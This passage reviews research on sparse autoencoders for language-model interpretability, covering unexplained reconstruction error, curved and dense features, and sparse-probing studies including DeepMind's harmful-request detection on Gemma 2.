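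They tested the estimates on data whose contents they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passed them through the SAE again with some latents masked. They added noise either to the input, to simulate a dense part, or to the output, to simulate error introduced by the SAE. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error.

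The same check failed on sums of random vectors. With 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at a time, the nonlinear share should have been constant when there was no noise, but it rose and fell with the number of hidden features. Engels and colleagues suggest that the check failed because random vectors lack the structure of real SAE directions. Another plausible reason is that 25 directions per dimension are too many for any linear map to cleanly separate the missing features from the others. If so, some of the nonlinear error could be ordinary features that the SAE has not learned, and the successful check would not have revealed this because it used directions from an SAE.

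### Why the size of a sparse sum is predictable

A linear map can predict an activation's squared length if features are perpendicular and each is either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose feature 1 has strength 2 when on and feature 2 has strength 3, with unit vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$ as their directions. The activation is then $0$, $2y_1$, $3y_2$ or $2y_1 + 3y_2$, with squared lengths of 0, 4, 9 and 13. The dot products of these four activations with the single vector $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$ are also 0, 4, 9 and 13.

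The match worsens gradually. If the two directions overlap by 0.1, the squared length with both features on is 14.2, but a linear prediction that is right for each feature alone still gives 13. The match also worsens when a feature's strength varies, because doubling the strength quadruples the squared length but only doubles the dot product. A vector whose size is highly predictable is therefore likely to be a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are rarely active together.

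The size of the full activation passed this test almost perfectly, which mildly supports the idea that the activation is a sparse sum. The linear error scored clearly higher than the nonlinear error. But this comparison is biased towards the linear error, which is a linear map of the activation and is therefore a sparse sum if the activation is one.

### Testing whether the two errors differ

Engels and colleagues next trained a new SAE on each error. They took the errors from an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because its linear and nonlinear errors are about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error ended with an FVU of 0.59, and the one trained on the linear error ended with 0.54. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from examples and use the explanation to predict where the latent would be active. Across 1,000 latents from each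 SAE, the predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error.

Both differences are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. Each new SAE left more than half of its target unexplained, and the gap would probably be much wider if the nonlinear error contained no unlearned features.

The linear and nonlinear errors do about equal harm for their size. Replacing the real activation with its reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting the next token, which raises its cross-entropy loss. Adding either error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the size of that error, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore contains part of the activation that affects the model's predictions.

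### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If some of an SAE's error comes from choosing the wrong latents, choosing better ones should reduce it. Gradient pursuit keeps the SAE's dictionary but replaces its one-step encoder with a greedy search, which adds one latent at a time and readjusts the strengths. With the same number of active latents, it reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. This suggests that a weak encoder causes little of the nonlinear error, although a greedy search may not find the best latents. The remaining possible causes are the learned directions, the limit on active latents, and structure that no sparse dictionary fits.

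SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model helped more. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the activation at layer 19 and the outputs of an attention block and an MLP. SAE reconstructions of these components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly by construction, because the nonlinear error is defined as $x - \hat{x} - b^*x$, which includes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

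*ReSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. It removes a linearly predictable component from the activations, trains the SAE on the rest, and then adds the component back. These SAEs explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve the model's predictions better when reconstructions replace activations at several layers at once. So the amount of dark matter alone doesn't reliably show how much an SAE's reconstructions will degrade the model's predictions.

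Training SAEs on narrower data can reduce the linear error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text only and repeated the dark matter analysis. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. The three-part model implies this result, since an SAE with fewer topics to cover can learn more of the features in each.

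*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps to explain which features an SAE can leave out. A feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. "Labrador" cannot stay there if the dictionary has a latent for "dog", because "labrador" is never present without "dog". In the best dictionary, the "dog" latent then tilts towards "labrador", even if the model represents the two in perpendicular directions. A feature without its own latent can therefore distort a learned one, which makes it harder to separate unlearned features from error that the SAE introduces.

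### Could circles be the nonlinear error?

One-dimensional latents fall short on both dark matter and the weekday circle. But the circle lies in a plane, and the dense part of the model excludes anything confined to a low-dimensional subspace, so any link between the circle and dark matter has to involve the other two parts of the error.

The kind of error depends on how the SAE represents the circle. If it misses the circle, a projection onto the plane recovers the missing part, so the error is linear. If it spans the plane with a few latents that can be active together, it can reconstruct the circle without error. Only tiling produces nonlinear error, because points between two latents are reconstructed slightly wrong. With one latent active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Tiling error on a circle therefore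 falls quickly as latents are added, whereas the nonlinear error in the middle layers hardly changes.

Shapes with more dimensions are harder to tile with latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on artificial spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell by only about 3% each time the number of latents doubled (a power law with exponent −0.05), and it was still falling at 10,000 latents.

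Their main worry was that common shapes might use up the dictionary. They treated training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ with the $n_i$ latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$. If β is smaller, it grows only as

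$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

because finer tiling of common shapes lowers the loss more than learning rare features does. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single such shape, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered three million features. The rare features left out would then add to the *linear* error, so shapes could enlarge the dark matter without being part of it.

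Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their own experiments give a good reason for doubt. When they let the distance from the centre vary, as it does in the cone-shaped features of GPT-2, the SAEs stopped tiling. They used about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, and gained nothing from more. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but Gemma Scope SAEs have few. However, Bhalla and colleagues found real shapes in Llama spread over many more latents than they have dimensions, so the artificial shapes in the experiments may be too simple.

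The best evidence that curvature matters comes from Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*. They compared the errors of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the geometry of the activations. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error falls as SAE width increases. In tests on 150 artificial shapes, SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast error fell, while curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained in the widest SAEs.

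The fitted floors in Gemma are also higher in more curved layers, but Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor in only six layers. They also measured the curvature of all activations in a layer together and did not split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. Curved features may well explain some of the nonlinear error, but nobody has traced a measurable share of it to a particular circle or other shape.

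### Signals that are almost always on

SAEs separately assume that features are sparse, and this assumption can fail even for a one-dimensional feature. In his thesis, Engels suggested that the subspaces SAEs miss contain inherently dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), including Engels and Tegmark, showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that such features exist. They studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected of being training artefacts. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on what was left learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model.

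Many dense latents form pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Some pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. One pair in layer 25 tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it made the model's predictions more confident.

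The SAE has learned these signals, so they are not dark matter themselves. They also fit in a small subspace, unlike the dense part in the three-part model. But they show that activations contain structure that a sparsity penalty is poorly suited to capture. Engels and colleagues had proposed adding a small dense side channel to SAEs for such structure.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines how a single direction can distort the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In many models, a few extremely large values put most of the variance along one direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly, so the reported FVU is much too low. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU for everything else is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. One of the paper's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but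 missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. In Gemma Scope 2, a later public collection of SAEs, the FVU outside that direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure.

Dark matter percentages from different models are therefore hard to compare. Extreme values probably did not distort the 2024 results for Llama 3.1 8B, because they occur mostly at the first token, which Engels and colleagues left out. Routing the dominant direction around the SAE cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen but by only 1 to 5% in the other models tested, so most of that error has other sources.

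### Adapting the model to the SAE

The group also tried leaving the error in place and changing the model instead. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Engels included in his thesis, the researchers froze an SAE inside a language model and trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices. The adapters were trained to make the model's output probabilities match those of the original model without the SAE. After training on 15 million tokens, they closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy loss caused by the SAE.

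Adjusting the SAE can also take surprisingly few parameters. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights, nearly the smallest possible, achieved more than half the improvement of retraining all of them. Much of the damage from SAE error therefore seems simple enough for a small correction to offset. But a lower loss does not mean that the latents explain more of the activation, and if researchers adapt the model itself, the SAE describes a slightly different network from the one they set out to understand.

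## Probing: do sparse autoencoders help to detect a known concept?

An SAE that misses part of every activation could still be useful if the part it captures contains the concepts people care about. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing SAE probes, which use a few selected latents, with ordinary probes on the whole activation.

### Why a few latents might be enough

An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study, has 3,584 entries, and a linear probe learns a weight for each. With only 20 labelled examples, many sets of weights separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them rely on coincidental patterns in those 20 texts. If one latent represents the concept, a probe limited to a few latents has far fewer ways to fit such coincidences. This limit is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

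SAE latents lose some of the information in the activation and add none about the text. The researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do worse than probes on the activations when good data were plentiful. They hoped SAE probes would do better when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

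Choosing the latents also takes data, which weakens the argument for sparse autoencoders when examples are scarce, the case where it should be strongest. With only a few examples of each class, some of the hundreds of thousands of latents will differ between the two classes by chance.

### How the researchers built and scored the probes

The study used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Every probe used the activation at the last token of the text. For Gemma 2 9B, that activation came from layer 20, where the ordinary probes did best.

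To build an SAE probe, the researchers compared the average strength of each latent in the two classes and kept the *k* latents with the largest difference:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\,\big|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are the average strengths of latent $i$ over the training texts with and without the property. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents, with *k* set to 16 or 128. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and took the highest L0 available at each width. In preliminary tests, a higher L0 had given better probes, while width had hardly mattered. The three widths and two values of *k* gave six SAE probes per task.

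Five baseline methods worked on the raw activation:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The measure of each probe's performance was its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the property than to a random text without it. Suppose two texts with the property score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

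### The "quiver of arrows"

A practitioner can try several methods on a task and keep the best, so the researchers asked how much adding SAE probes to those methods would help. They called the set of available methods a quiver and each method an arrow. From a quiver of baselines, they picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data, separate from the training and test data, and recorded its AUC on the test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the quiver and repeated the procedure. The gain from SAE probes is the second test AUC minus the first, and it can be negative.

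Picking the winner on the test data instead would favor methods that scored well by chance. Suppose all eleven methods have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moves each test score independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five baselines will then score 0.823 on average, and the best of all eleven methods 0.832. Adding the six SAE probes would thus appear to improve the AUC by almost 0.01, even though they are no better than the baselines.

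The group ran into this problem. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post of March 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels recalled that SAE probes had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets. But when they chose methods by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better one. The final design still has a small test-set leak, because they chose the SAEs and values of *k* by average test score, but that should have favoured the SAE probes.

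### Results in easy and difficult conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because the probe that scores best on the validation data may not score best on the test data.

The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What they varied | What they compared |
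|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quivers with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quivers with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Shifted texts | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in 8 datasets | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

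The quiver works only if the validation data resemble the test data, so the last two rows compare single methods. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of the four conditions, at any setting. On shifted texts, where a probe based on real concepts should have done well, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

The best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when the researchers compared their test scores directly, without the quiver. This comparison avoids the objection that six SAE probes have six chances to be picked by mistake. The researchers found the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B in every condition they repeated, but they did not repeat the test on shifted texts. With ample data, the SAE probe on Llama did noticeably better on a few datasets but had no advantage on average.

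Kantamneni and Engels had been more hopeful in a first post in November 2024, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!". They later added a note calling their results "substantially more negative".

### A latent for "living room" that missed the French

One of the tasks with shifted texts shows how an SAE probe can fail. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and a single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. Its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate that its activity depended on the language.

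They also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the poor results. For three tasks on which the SAE probes did badly, OpenAI's o1 model ranked the eight chosen latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. Cutting the probe down to one latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on the third. These gains are small compared with the losses from the shift, so most of the problem lies in latents that sound relevant but do not generalise. The descriptions were also a poor guide to which latents would generalise. In the living-room task, the latent that o1 ranked last, for laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French texts than any of the other seven.

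### Pooling over a whole text

The negative result seemed to conflict with earlier work at Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. This method, called max-pooling, suits latents well because a latent for a dangerous pathogen needs to be active only once. They also max-pooled the raw activations for their baseline, but a single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself, so its maximum is not very informative.

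Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 60 datasets. Against baselines that used the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time without pooling and 19.6% with it. The researchers then gave the baseline a better way to use the whole text:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and the learned vector $v$ detects the property. Adding this attention-pooled probe to the baselines reduced the share of SAE wins to 8.7%. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60. They fit 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so the changes in the share of SAE wins may come from fewer than ten datasets.

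Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes pooled over tokens, used every latent, and reduced each latent to on or off. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the baselines used only a single token. When the MIT group tried the on-or-off step with its own pooled probes, performance got worse.

### Finding faults in the data

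The latents were more useful for inspecting the datasets. One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a single latent from the million-latent SAE reached an AUC of 0.76 on it. Many of the sentences where the latent's prediction differed from the label were mislabeled, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA lists as grammatical. The researchers had three large language models vote on 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them.

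On the sentences whose labels the vote overturned, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which in turn clearly beat logistic regression. All three probes were trained on the faulty labels, and a probe with one latent is the least able to fit their errors. But the three were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single latent must have been less accurate than the others on sentences whose labels were right.

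In another dataset, meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT text, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style.

Logistic regression could expose both faults. It marked some of the same CoLA sentences as ungrammatical, and when the researchers ran the human-or-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They had not expected the baseline method to work and tried it only because Nanda suggested it as a check. Kantamneni and Engels still found using SAEs considerably easier, since public tools such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and examples for each latent. They also doubted that the baseline would catch a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, because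 a single direction mixes together all the cues that latents separate.

### Do better SAEs make better probes?

If SAEs did poorly because they were immature, newer designs should do better. The group compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

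The probing test may be too coarse to show modest progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite. The most reliable measure it tested was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, but even this had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. Two other measures failed several of the checks, and the paper advises against using them.

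A good probing score is also only weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well at sparse probing as fully trained ones.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a parallel test on a task that matters in practice, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two tests are not fully independent.

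The probes had to detect whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text, for example to ask how many words it had. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

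An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these new prompts. No single latent could even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which removes the limit on the number of latents. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the real activation, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The drop on new prompts, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means the probe ranks roughly one pair in 20 the wrong way round, up from one in a thousand. Some of what the probe on the real activation relied on must therefore have been in the SAE error.

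The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE probe could at best have tied with it, so this task could not have shown an advantage for SAEs, but it does show a clear disadvantage. Smith and colleagues also found a misleading cue in their data by examining a latent, much as the MIT group did with the ChatGPT texts. One of the best latents for spotting harmful requests turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed that cue from the data, which presumably made the linear probe more robust as well.

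The team announced it would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It based the decision on several results, including that other groups had not beaten baselines when they used SAEs to steer models and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. It continued to use SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained failures.

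Engels later joined the same team. In a forum comment about probes in general, Engels wrote that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe, except when cost matters, when one cannot trust the model's answer (about deception, for example), when the right prompt is hard to find, or when the model's stated confidence is unreliable.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

In the discussion of the March 2025 post, Demian Till argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and one latent for every feature of the model, might do worse than an ordinary probe. The study used one layer for all tasks, and the model may represent some of the concepts clearly only at another layer. It may not represent others, such as logical entailment, at any layer. A concept may also be a combination of too many features for a probe with a limited number of latents. In all three cases, an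 ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals to get an answer.

The third reason fits the data best. On almost all datasets, the AUC kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents, usually without a sharp jump, as one would expect if a concept is spread over many of them. But an imperfect SAE that splits one concept into fragments would produce the same curve. Till also suggested that baselines could build new features with nonlinear methods, but this can't explain much, because plain logistic regression was most often the best baseline.

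Another participant in the same discussion replied that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use SAEs to discover features. The results may mean that SAEs faithfully capture the model's concepts, but that these differ from the concepts people ask about. SAEs would then still be much less useful for practical tasks. According to a further reply, using one layer did somewhat favour the baselines, but testing more layers probably would not change much.

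The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a related objection to DeepMind's conclusions. Marks argued that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into such concepts, the classifiers could still fail to generalise better, so Marks thought the failure was more informative about interpretability in general than about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because they had failed to learn it or because the model has no such concept.

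A commenter in that exchange illustrated the second possibility with "schmarmful intent", a hypothetical concept of the model's own that has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the dataset defines it. A latent for this concept would not quite match the benchmark's labels, but it would be the right one to study for someone who wants to understand the model. As a fairer test, the commenter proposed predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

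### Known and unknown concepts

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues used the distinction between known and unknown concepts to reconcile the conflicting results on SAEs. The probing studies had tested SAEs on known concepts, but SAEs may still be good at finding unknown ones. The question marks in DeepMind's data and the full stops in the ChatGPT data are small examples of this, since nobody was looking for either.

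This defence falls short of the original hope, because a method can suggest useful hypotheses without finding the variables that a model computes with. A DeepMind researcher in the exchange with Marks now groups SAEs with clustering algorithms, and is unsure whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that need less compute and no access to a model's internals.

Marks expects most of the value to come from a third kind of task, where people know the concept but have no data that isolate it. In earlier work, Marks and co-authors had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They picked out the latents that looked related to gender and switched them off, without using any examples labelled by gender. A simple baseline, deleting the gendered words from the text, later did well here too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier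 than it seemed and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but maintained that few other techniques could even be tried on them.
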